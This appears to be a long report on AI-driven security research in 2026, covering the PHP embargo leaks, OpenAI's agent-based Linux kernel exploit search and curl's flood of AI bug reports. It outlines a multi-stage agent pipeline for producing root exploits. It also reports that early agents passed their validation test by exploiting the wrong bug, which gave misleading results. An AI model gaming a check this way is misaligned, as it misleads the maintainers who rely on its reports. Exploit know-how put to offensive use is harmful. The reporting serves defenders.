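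AI makes the problem worse by making it faster to turn a fix into an attack. Dusch pointed out that this is true even when the fix is available only as a compiled program. AI also makes vague hints more dangerous, so a company can leak a flaw without revealing any technical details. According to Lorenc, Chainguard needed only the name of the software and one night to find the flaw.

In an earlier policy, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, OpenAI expected its models to find increasingly complex bugs, which might need more collaboration and time to fix. In *The defender's window is closing*, it warned that fleets of AI agents could exploit weaknesses long before people could find and patch them. If both predictions are right, the hardest flaws will need long embargoes, but those embargoes will become harder to keep.

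### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's plan is meant for critical flaws that affect many products at once. According to Zorz, the company said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months", so the PHP case is a useful test of whether the plan would work next time.

**1. Confirm and repair.** Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for related bugs. This search was especially important for PHP because, as Dusch explained, the same mistake could occur in many places, and missing one would mean another release. The November updates had to complete the PHP2Shell fix, so even a careful first stage doesn't guarantee a complete patch.

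**2. Give key organisations a head start.** A distributor might use the time to adapt the fix for an older release, a host to test a temporary protection, and a security company to write firewall rules. Much of this worked for PHP. Cloudflare and others prepared rules, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know. Reaching those hosts may have been one of OpenAI's most useful contributions, because a small volunteer project can't easily find the right person at every large company.

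**3. Bring in governments.** For PHP, OpenAI and its partners contacted three US bodies (the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA) and international partners. A government can reach public agencies that don't follow PHP's announcements, and advance notice probably helped CISA publish its alert on the day of the release. But some governments attack other people's computers, and an unpatched PHP flaw would be very valuable for that. None of the leaks with a known source came from a government, so the PHP case provides no evidence that this happened.

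**4. Wider notification.** Once the fix and the disclosure plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators. PHP's secrecy failed at roughly this stage. Chainguard received the details five days before the planned release, and the known leaks followed within three days. A shorter final period would have given people less time to leak the details, but it might also have left more distributors without a tested package.

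**5. Help people update.** After the release, those involved publish guidance and keep supporting operators. InfoQ reported that operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether it had arrived. Better guidance would help with all three, especially if the team wrote it before the fourth stage and kept it ready in case of a leak, since false advice was already spreading on 20 October.

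### Who hears early, and who can end the embargo

OpenAI proposes three criteria for early access: what an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The same criteria apply to comparable organisations, and maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only what it needs for its job, such as signs of an attack to look for in network logs or a complete working exploit.

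These rules are sensible, but they probably would not have prevented the PHP leaks. Chainguard distributes PHP, needed time to build its images and had a good reason to receive the patch, so it would presumably have qualified. Giving it less information would not have helped much, because what it published was the fix. Calif knew about the flaw without being told, because it had found it. The third criterion is also hard to judge in advance. After October, maintainers have better evidence about a few companies, but most of the nearly 100 vendors kept the secret, and some of those might act differently under pressure.

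The plan also lists four reasons to reconsider the timetable: attackers exploiting the flaw, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, and a stalled repair that increases the risk to users. At least one of these, a leak, occurred in the PHP case. Adermann said the PHP team had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in, but Chainguard released its images anyway.

A group therefore needs to agree beforehand on who can end an embargo and what counts as exploitation. Lorenc treated reports of attacks as sufficient, which lets any probe end the embargo. Adermann wanted confirmation that an attack had succeeded, which may keep a fix from users until somebody has already broken into a server. A reasonable compromise would be to let reports of probing trigger an immediate meeting and leave the decision to the maintainers. The group would still have to trust companies that have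 the patch not to publish it, but a company that did so couldn't claim the rules were unclear.

The fourth reason, a stalled repair, might have helped with PHP's earlier two-year delay. But in 2024 nobody had shown that an attack was possible, so the flaw might not have entered a process for critical vulnerabilities.

OpenAI left several of the hardest questions open. It asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last, how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It described a possible future in which constant scanning of the whole internet either alerts site owners or patches their systems directly.

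Talos expects half of PHP systems to stay vulnerable, and automatic patching could help some of them. But the PHP fix was incomplete, and a faulty patch applied to millions of websites at once could do a lot of harm. Owners might also object to a stranger changing their server. Starting by alerting them is much safer.

### The PHP Foundation's reforms

The Foundation's reforms, including the security team's move towards majority decisions, mostly address the delay before August. *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*, a Czech news report by Krčmář, also describes plans for more experts, auditors and tools. The tools already in use include the Foundation's test environments for every platform PHP supports, which should make it easier to reproduce a report and check a fix.

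What the Foundation can change depends on the security team, which runs separately from it. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and Foundation-paid developers. The Foundation can pay for people's time and help coordinate their work, but the team still makes the decisions about PHP's security. Majority voting should speed up those decisions. However, it also makes a flawed fix easier to approve when only one person has noticed the problem and objects, so the extra reviewers matter too.

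The release also depended on people outside the Foundation, such as Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who prepared installable packages after the date moved. An embargo timetable that relies on a volunteer being free on a particular Wednesday could easily fail, even if the companies in the group keep the secret.

These reforms would have done little to prevent the October leaks, which came largely from companies outside PHP. In November PHP was more open and announced critical updates before releasing them. This gives every operator the same chance to arrange staff and maintenance time, without a list of privileged recipients. But attackers also learn which software to search, much as Chainguard did from the tip of 16 October, so the release has to follow soon after the announcement.

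## OpenAI's own search of operating systems and browsers

The PHP flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server, but often only from an account with limited rights. To take over the whole machine, the attacker would then need a second flaw, called a local privilege escalation flaw, that lets an ordinary user become "root", the account with full control. OpenAI's own researchers have been looking for such flaws in operating systems, and in a single run in October 2026 their AI agents demonstrated 948 of them in the Linux kernel.

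### Which work belongs to the programme

When OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June, it also listed flaws that its models had helped find in three operating systems and three browsers. OpenAI presented these as results of Daybreak as a whole, so they don't count towards Patch the Planet's record. Some of the work on the operating system FreeBSD comes closest to being an exception, because researchers at Calif, a partner in Patch the Planet, did it.

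Sources disagree about how the October run relates to Patch the Planet. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI developed the search process within the programme. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the programme a smaller role, in which its partners help OpenAI with the reports that still need attention. The smaller role seems more likely, since engagements in the programme normally begin with an engineer asking the maintainers what they need. It is safest to treat the search as OpenAI's own work and the follow-up as shared, and not to add the 948 flaws to the 2,055 issues on the programme's tracker.

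### The June findings

| Software | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Linux | 24 working local privilege escalations and 8 demonstrations that leaked kernel memory addresses |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old flaw that could give an ordinary user full control |
| FreeBSD | 34 confirmed vulnerabilities, with 7 demonstrations of local privilege escalation |
| Chrome | Five exploitable flaws in V8, the part that runs JavaScript |
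| Safari | More than ten exploitable flaws, found in about a week |
| Firefox | One flaw in its support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages |

GPT-5.5-Cyber picked out the parts of Linux's more than 30 million lines of code that matter for security, flagged hundreds of possible flaws and tested them on running software. The 24 and the 8 include only the flaws for which it automatically produced a demonstration, so they are a minimum for what it found.

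The OpenBSD flaw was in the kernel's semaphores, which programs use to take turns with a shared resource. The kernel could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their own code, so the flaw's age shows that even careful reviewers can miss a flaw for a long time. By contrast, three of the five Chrome flaws were only days old when OpenAI found them and Chrome's developers fixed them. It is best to find flaws this early, because the fix may arrive before most users have received the faulty code.

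OpenAI's Preparedness team found the Firefox flaw (CVE-2026-8390) with GPT-5.5 while testing how dangerous the model was. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new attacks on popular software. According to OpenAI, the fix led entrants to withdraw five of the six registered Firefox entries, and nobody successfully attacked Firefox at the contest.

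If all five entries depended on that flaw, several teams and an AI model found the same bug at about the same time, which is the kind of duplicate discovery that Linux's security team complains about. But OpenAI doesn't give the contestants' reasons. Some may have relied on other bugs that Mozilla fixed at the same time, or had an attack that wasn't reliable enough. The shared-bug explanation is plausible, but Mozilla or the contestants would need to confirm it.

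### How the October run worked

OpenAI ran its kernel search in mid-October and published the results on 4 November as *A thousand fewer paths to root*. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) and the Russian news post *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) both report that OpenAI used an unreleased cybersecurity model. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, possibly because OpenAI had used earlier models in earlier runs.

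Leong (2026) outlines the search's several stages in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. As an invented example, suppose the kernel contains a function that changes a device's settings without checking whether the user is allowed to change them.

1. Scout agents look for code worth auditing. They might select this function because any user's program can call it. They don't have to decide whether it contains a bug.
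2. Analyst agents read the selected code closely and flag suspicious logic. One of them might notice the missing check.
3. Validation agents write a small test program and run it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can safely crash. If the function refuses the change after all, perhaps because other code makes the check first, the finding stays unproven.
4. Exploit agents try to turn the confirmed bug into full control of the machine, with Linux's standard protections switched on. The function might control something harmless, such as the brightness of a keyboard light, in which case they would fail.
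5. The system drafts a patch, here one that adds the missing check, and people review it.

Dividing the search between scouts and analysts solves a problem Trail of Bits had with zlib, where a single agent kept returning to the code it had examined first. The scouts selected 5,034 areas, averaging about 550 lines, so an analyst could concentrate on a small piece of code.

The main risk is that the scouts pass over code that contains serious flaws. They selected only about 7% of the kernel. Because they were looking for the parts most likely to contain flaws, the number found there can't be multiplied by 14 to estimate the total for the whole kernel.

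The fullest figures for each stage come from Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | 5,034 areas with 2.8 million lines |
| Possible flaws flagged | 2,308, in 12 hours |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724, in 30 hours |
| Working attacks that gained full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those attacks | 948 |

The agents also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks. The analysts flagged more than three possible flaws a minute, faster than any human team could have checked them. The system reproduced 75% of them, a very high share for AI bug reports. The other 25% weren't necessarily false positives, since the system lacked the time or the right conditions to test some of them.

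The count fell from 1,169 to 948 because OpenAI removed duplicates, which are attacks that take different routes but depend on the same flaw. The 1,724 may contain duplicates too, because OpenAI seems to have removed them only at the end.

### A mistake in the validation

In an early run, an agent could pass the test of gaining full control without exploiting the vulnerability it was supposed to be testing. OpenAI found that 20 of 200 successful attacks had used a different one.

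Suppose an agent has to test bug A but reaches full control through bug B. The system records A as critical, although A may be harmless. A maintainer then fixes A, runs the demonstration again and finds that it still works. The maintainer could lose hours looking for a mistake in a correct patch.

OpenAI tightened the procedure after discovering this. If it had not, and the same 10% rate had applied in October, about 95 of the 948 results would have been wrong. The episode is a good reason for people to check even results that come with a working attack. Antipov says specialists check the cause of each bug, the attack and the proposed patch before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's developers.

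The patches need that check most. OpenAI says in its summary that the system "validated and generated patches for" the 948 flaws, but a working attack shows only that a flaw is real. The patch may still be bad, as 1Password's study showed for difficult bugs.

### How dangerous the flaws are

To exploit any of the 948 flaws, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the Linux machine, as a student can on a shared university computer. None of the flaws lets a stranger break in over the internet. The attacks worked on particular configurations, so some machines may not be exposed to all of them.

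Extra protection seems to help a great deal. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the attacks, about 2%, gained full control in the test environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest that uses a hardened version of Linux with fewer features exposed to attackers. The agents had built their attacks for an ordinary Linux distribution, so attacks designed for the kernelCTF environment might do better. And 21 is still a lot, given that contestants had demonstrated only 26 such attacks in all of 2026.

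OpenAI also identified at least ten attack techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, and withheld the details. OpenAI proves flaws by exploiting them, and the working attacks help maintainers choose what to fix first, which is valuable in a project where most CVEs are minor. One drawback is that OpenAI now holds more than a thousand of these attacks and has to keep them secret until users have the fixes.

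### What $1,280 pays for

The run used $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. This average includes money spent on candidates that came to nothing. The same sum also paid for finding the information leaks, and other bugs that the system reproduced but couldn't exploit, which aren't counted in the 948.

The price has fallen quickly.

| Search | Model | Attacks that gained full control | API cost | Cost of each |
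|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | Not given | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October | Unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

At July's cost per flaw, October's budget would have paid for finding about 390 flaws. The October search found about 560 more than that, even though Linux's developers had spent another three months fixing bugs and strengthening the kernel. The additional finds presumably came from a better model, a better search process or both.

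OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes at Pwn2Own and a similar contest, TyphoonPWN, which have paid roughly $20,000 to $70,000 for an attack of this kind. At those rates, 948 attacks would be worth $18.9–66.3 million. The prizes roughly indicate what skilled people expect to be paid for this work, but the total is a poor guide to the value of the whole batch, since no contest would buy 948 attacks at full price.

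The $1.2 million is also far less than the full cost of making Linux safer. API credits measure what OpenAI charges for a model's use, which may be more or less than what OpenAI spends to run it. The sum excludes training the model, the salaries of the people who built the search system, the earlier runs they learned from, and nearly all the work after the system drafts a patch.

Suppose an OpenAI specialist spends two hours checking each flaw and its patch, and a kernel maintainer spends another two. These figures are invented and optimistic, since maintainers of other projects say they spend hours to days assessing a single report. Checking all 948 flaws would take 3,792 hours, or about a year's work for two people. At $100 an hour, this would add only $400 to the cost of each flaw. Finding reviewers is a bigger problem than money, because few people know a given part of the kernel well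 enough to approve a change, they have other work to do, and OpenAI's API credits can't increase their number.

### What the kernel's developers did and said

OpenAI spent ten days on the run and its analysis. By the end, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main version of the kernel. Patches were ready or in preparation for another 43, and developers were discussing 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, that leaves 545 flaws, or 57%, with no visible progress.

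Some headlines and summaries left out how few of the vulnerabilities had been fixed. Leong wrote that OpenAI had "found and fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerability loopholes", when about 6% had a fix. OpenAI's own title is premature too, though the section heading "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities" is fair about the pace, since 61 fixes in ten days is fast.

According to Radar Digital, the figures also reflect the kernel developers' independent work, so the 61 can't be read as the number of OpenAI's patches that maintainers accepted. Some developers may have fixed a flaw before OpenAI's report reached them. The public discussions are also a risk, because attackers can read them before a fix is ready.

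OpenAI said it had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious. No kernel maintainer appears to have commented publicly on this batch. Maintainers' comments on AI-generated work in general have been mixed.

Linus Torvalds was cautiously hopeful a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes his weekly update, in which he gave "various AI fixes" as one reason the latest test version was so big. He passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on eBPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel, that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that fixes might be starting to catch up.

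That same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, told the kernel mailing list that because of the amount of AI-generated work, he would generally review changes only in the areas he maintains himself. He said such work had grown from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review".

Torvalds and Stoakes could both be right, since eBPF may have a smaller backlog or more reviewers than the areas Stoakes was helping with. But OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that the flood has peaked. Its October model found far more flaws than its July model in a kernel that had supposedly become safer, so a quiet period may last only until the next model comes out. TechSpot reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release is now approaching 2,000. OpenAI found about half that many flaws in a single run, each serious enough to give an attacker full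 control.

### Automated search compared with an engineer's week

| | Engineer-led programme | October kernel run |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 72 codebases | 7% of one kernel |
| Time | About five months | Ten days |
| Result | 2,055 potential bugs reported | 948 flaws demonstrated |
| Fixed when last counted | 472 (23%) | 61 (6%) |
| Published cost | None | $1.2 million in API credits |

The kernel run clearly produced more findings than the programme, and its count is stricter. Each of the 948 comes with a working attack, while the programme's tracker includes duplicates and reports that maintainers may reject. The shares fixed can't be compared fairly, because maintainers had months to deal with many of the programme's reports.

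If a week of an engineer's time costs, say, $20,000, the eight aiohttp CVEs cost $2,500 each, about twice OpenAI's $1,280 per kernel flaw. The real gap is smaller, because the engineer's price includes an expert's check and OpenAI's does not. The kernel flaws were probably harder to find, and they are more serious than most of those in aiohttp, so the automated search still looks like better value for a target as large as a kernel. For a small library, a specialist with Codex may be enough.

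The engineer puts less load on reviewers. The programme averages 29 reports per codebase, and the engineer agrees the work with the maintainers beforehand, while the October run produced 948 results for one project. The kernel has many more maintainers than aiohttp, but each flaw has to go to the people who know that part of the code, and some of them may receive dozens.

A report that includes a working attack is easier for maintainers to handle because they don't have to argue about whether the flaw is real, though they still have to decide whether the patch is correct.

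OpenAI can reduce the load by sending its reports gradually, but somebody else may find a flaw before OpenAI reports it. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

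## How open-source maintainers have responded

Like kernel developers, other open-source maintainers are receiving more valid AI reports than they can comfortably handle. One of the fullest public accounts comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and library with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project almost every week. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl's code shortly before Patch the Planet launched.

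### How AI slop ended curl's bug bounty

From April 2019, people who found vulnerabilities in curl could earn a bug bounty. The scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%.

In May 2025 Stenberg started asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. He said in a post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that curl had yet to receive "a single valid security report done with AI help". The measures didn't work for long. The Linux news site LWN reports that people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and that anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

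Stenberg ended curl's bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping that fewer people would invent flaws if nobody paid for them. Money was probably only part of the problem, since HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. curl's problem with slop in 2025 seems to have been unusually bad.

The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved back a month later without restoring the bounty. On GitHub, the team could not publish rejected reports, label slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing it.

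### Better reports, and more of them

Stenberg's opinion of AI tools had begun to change before the bounty ended. In autumn 2025, researcher Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible bugs found with AI-assisted tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" and had soon merged 22 fixes. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison counted 49 completed pull requests that credited the list.

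The reports that strangers sent to curl improved in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The improvement may be partly because curl had just stopped paying for reports, but better tools were probably the main cause. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and Wireshark, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which the change to curl's bounty can't explain. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) also describes a marked improvement a few months into the year.

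The Linux Foundation's October survey still found slop at the largest projects. Part of the disagreement may be over what "slop" means. Stenberg uses it for reports that are wrong or misleading, while some of his readers use it for anything made with AI.

Stenberg was less impressed by the publicity around particular models. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos used it to scan curl for him, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", but also that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older code analysers. His verdict on Mythos rested on one codebase, where other AI tools' findings had already led to 200–300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

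### What he said about Trail of Bits' week

The Trail of Bits engineer finished work on curl in early June. Stenberg described the result in his weekly email, *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, ten days before OpenAI announced the programme. He knew only that the firm had "some kind of cooperation" with OpenAI. The engineer had delivered 22 issues, which "gave us a little more to work on". This table compares the week with two searches that used Anthropic's models:

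| Search | What the finders reported | What curl's team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 vulnerability; the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 invalid reports |

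Trail of Bits' one vulnerability in 22 issues can't fairly be compared with the higher 15–16% rate that curl gets from its ordinary reports, because people who send curl a security report are claiming to have found a vulnerability. Trail of Bits sent a mixed list, and Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 22 it considered vulnerabilities. The engineer was also searching code that curl's developers had already scanned with OpenAI's Codex Security.

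Still, others found many bugs that the engineer had not. The curl release of 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project at the time, and the security company Aisle had reported six of them. The engineer's own check seems to have removed most false positives, but a few got past it.

Techzine found it notable that curl had joined, since Stenberg is a prominent critic of AI reports, and expected the programme to be a welcome change for him. But by June he was mostly complaining about how many reports were correct. An accurate list of 22 more issues adds slightly to that problem unless it comes with fixes, and his email doesn't mention any.

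### A month off, then minor flaws in public

In May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time checking them, writing patches and preparing advisories. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours, and he was worried about his teammates.

The curl team responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July, which it called the "summer of bliss". The maintainers went on holiday, reviewed features that had been waiting and improved the documentation. Stenberg (2026) called it "possibly our best project decision in a long while", and several other projects followed curl's example. The flood of reports he feared in August didn't come. According to *Daniel's week* of 8 August, the first week brought seven reports, one of which identified a real, low-severity vulnerability.

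The break clearly helped the maintainers. It is harder to say whether it was safe for users, because someone who found a serious flaw in July could have kept quiet and exploited it. Stenberg said he didn't know yet whether anyone had, but he would be surprised if they had.

The relief was temporary. On 14 October curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, beating June's record. On 26 October it began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and kept private reporting only for more serious ones. Stenberg said the key maintainers were all overloaded and called the change a survival strategy.

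This abandons coordinated disclosure for most of curl's vulnerabilities. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports, check that fixes are complete and write advisories. Attackers can also read about a flaw before users have a fix, and he accepts this risk only for flaws that can't do terrible damage. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below the threshold for private handling. He says dismissing minor reports wouldn't work, because a finder can appeal and another organisation may then issue the CVE.

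Handling a flaw in public seems reasonable when almost nobody could trigger it. Many of curl's recent reports involve such flaws, which require odd combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Public handling is riskier for medium-severity flaws, and a rushed severity judgement could make a dangerous flaw public.

At the end of October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November, a single email with 45 suspected vulnerabilities tested the new process. Stenberg posted them over several days to spare his team. Forty-one pointed to real problems, but most were trivial, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. He said curl might reconsider taking part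 if the findings stayed this minor.

But in September, before curl had enrolled, an Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find the project's most serious flaw in years (CVE-2026-92392), only the third since 2021 that it has rated "high". Leaving the service therefore wouldn't necessarily stop such reports from arriving. Stenberg also thought somebody else would have found and reported most of the 45 anyway.

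His forecasts show how quickly the work grew. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in June he expected more than 70. By November the team had confirmed 81.

### Banning AI, disclosing it or trusting it

Projects also have to decide whether to accept AI-written code. Their policies range from disclosure rules to outright bans, according to RedMonk's *Don't Submit Code You Don't Understand*, an interview with Angie Byron, who leads applied AI work at the website-building system Drupal.

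Some opponents object to AI on ethical grounds and don't want large AI companies to gain control over open source. They tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replies that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities because somebody used AI to find them. His answer is convincing for bug reports but doesn't settle whether projects should accept AI-written code. A project can refuse an AI-written patch and write its own, but refusing a report leaves the flaw in place. A project that bans AI-written code could still use Patch the Planet for its findings, since maintainers can ask for issues without patches, as Go's maintainers did.

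A more practical reason for strict rules is to save reviewers' time. Alex Gaynor, who maintains cryptography libraries for Python, has received poor pull requests that looked like the output of a weak model, and he calls them a waste of time. He doesn't mind people using models as long as the results aren't bad. But a model can produce a lot of bad code with a plausible explanation, and a maintainer has to read the code to discover that it's bad.

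RedMonk points out that maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor is a person or an agent acting for one. A disclosure rule is meant to fix this, but it depends on honesty, and when curl asked about AI use, it got honest answers for only three or four reports. Disclosure might work better for code, because regular contributors have a reputation to protect. A ban on AI-written patches also depends on honesty, because a maintainer usually can't prove that a competent patch came from a model.

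Developers at the other extreme let agents merge code that nobody has read. Something close to this happened to curl in November, when somebody published a Rust version that AI agents had written in a little over three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. During the same weeks, curl's developers made more than 200 bug fixes that the Rust version lacks. Stenberg argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that a project depends on decades of maintenance by people who know it.

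curl's own policy lies between the two. Stenberg (2026), in *A human in control*, says contributors may use AI to write code, but people review and take responsibility for everything the project merges. He wants to know how curl works, because this helps him make better decisions and find bugs. The project also runs AI review tools on pull requests. They can't replace human reviewers, but in complicated changes they often find another problem or two after the people have finished. He asks contributors to write their own messages, since a long AI-generated text makes it harder to work together.

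A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, is more enthusiastic. In a comment on Stenberg's April post, the developer said AI tools let the project find bugs before attackers do. Some of these bugs were more than ten years old and might have become dangerous if a new feature had been added. The tools also flag code comments that contradict what the code does. HAProxy's developers expected a few busy months, followed by fewer bug reports and emergency releases.

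OpenSSF's guide argues that AI can supply expertise that understaffed projects lack. This seems right for finding and explaining flaws. It is less clear for approving changes, because a maintainer who needs a model to explain the code may be unable to spot the model's mistakes.

Patch the Planet's agent-written patches fit curl's rule as long as the project's maintainers review what they merge. PHP's security team is stricter and has a person work on every patch.

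### What the participants say

Trail of Bits' programme page has statements from nine maintainers, all of them favourable. Because the firm chose the statements, they are most useful as evidence of what maintainers value when an engagement goes well.

Six of the nine praise the engineers or the team, while only two credit the models. One maintainer called it "quite a joy" to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. Another praised reports that had all the essential information without the padding and overconfidence common in AI writing. Stenberg complains about the same padding in the reports curl receives. If OpenAI had given these projects only its models, it probably wouldn't have earned most of this praise.

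Two statements mention flaws that earlier searches had missed. One is from the audited project where the engineers found nine more vulnerabilities in four days. The other is from the maintainer who enjoyed handing over triage, who said that several audits and an extensive AI search had missed some of the bugs. These claims are more persuasive than general praise because they compare the programme with other work on the same code, but they don't show how serious the flaws were.

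Accounts of the patches vary more. One maintainer said the patches needed only minor tweaks. But maintainers have closed dozens of the programme's pull requests without merging them, and none of the nine statements comes from a maintainer who was unhappy with a patch.

One grateful maintainer now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports, many with proposed fixes", and a much better idea of what securing the project will take. But the reports also create a lot of work. Curl's team needed days just to make a first assessment of 45 reports, and a smaller project with several hundred could be busy for months after the engineer leaves.

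### Does a week of help last?

Trail of Bits says it wants to leave projects "measurably better off", but it hasn't proposed a measure. The number of bugs found is a poor one, since it is little guide to how many remain. In *Daniel's week* of 26 June, Stenberg suggests a better one, based on how long each newly reported vulnerability had been in the code.

In June, the median age of curl's reported vulnerabilities was still over six years, and one of the 18 the project had just fixed dated from March 2001. A median that high suggests that the project is still working through old mistakes and that more are probably waiting to be found. If the median fell to a few months, that could mean that few old mistakes remain and reviewers are catching new ones soon after developers make them. The measure isn't perfect, because a badly written new feature would also lower the median.

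By this standard, the tests and automatic checks the engineers leave behind are the most promising part of the programme, but somebody has to maintain them and deal with what they find.

A clean result from an AI scan goes out of date quickly. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that Aisle found six more vulnerabilities within days. Aisle sells a competing tool and benefits from advertising this, but curl's records fit the claim. On 24 August three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, which fixed nine. The October release fixed another 22.

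A maintainer who gets six months of ChatGPT Pro might therefore lose access just as a better model starts finding flaws that the old one missed. The subscription and API credits should still be useful, particularly to a small project that has never scanned its code. They would add less at curl, which was overloaded and already had Codex Security and several rival tools.

The curl project is short of people. Bressers (2026), who interviewed Stenberg and a fellow maintainer for a podcast, says that finding a vulnerability now takes much less work, while fixing one takes as much as before. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect them to. No new customers signed up for paid support during the July break, although only paying customers could count on help.

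The AI code-review company CodeRabbit agrees that money matters more to maintainers than free tools, according to All Things Open's *The million dollar question*. CodeRabbit is an interested party, but it gives curl $1,000 a month. Alpha-Omega, which funded PHP's security team, has awarded more than $20 million in grants. Its grant to PHP paid for six months of full-time work, compared with Patch the Planet's single week. According to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Alpha-Omega's aim has moved from chasing bugs to building lasting security habits in important projects and giving maintainers their own AI tools.

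A longer relationship with an outside company can help too. Aisle's engineers have worked with curl for about a year. They have found 35 of its published vulnerabilities, more than any other group, and written several dozen changes to its code. They had time to learn how the project works and what its maintainers want, which is hard to do in a week. Stenberg says curl has had no comparable relationship with any other security organisation.

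A week of an engineer's work could make a lasting difference to a small library with few tests, because the engineer can set up checks that its maintainers never had time to build. A project like curl already has those checks, so it would probably gain more from regular visits by the same engineer or from money to hire another maintainer.

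## What the press made of it, and what OpenAI stands to gain

Maintainers could judge Patch the Planet by the reports they received, but journalists covering the launch on 22 June had little information beyond what OpenAI and Trail of Bits told them. Much of the early coverage therefore repeats the companies' announcements. The most useful articles also include an interview or raise doubts.

### The launch coverage

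WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* contained the most reporting. It presented the launch as part of a race with Anthropic, whose Mythos models had worried the US government. Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, earlier that month after the White House imposed export controls on them. WIRED also noted that both companies were preparing to go public.

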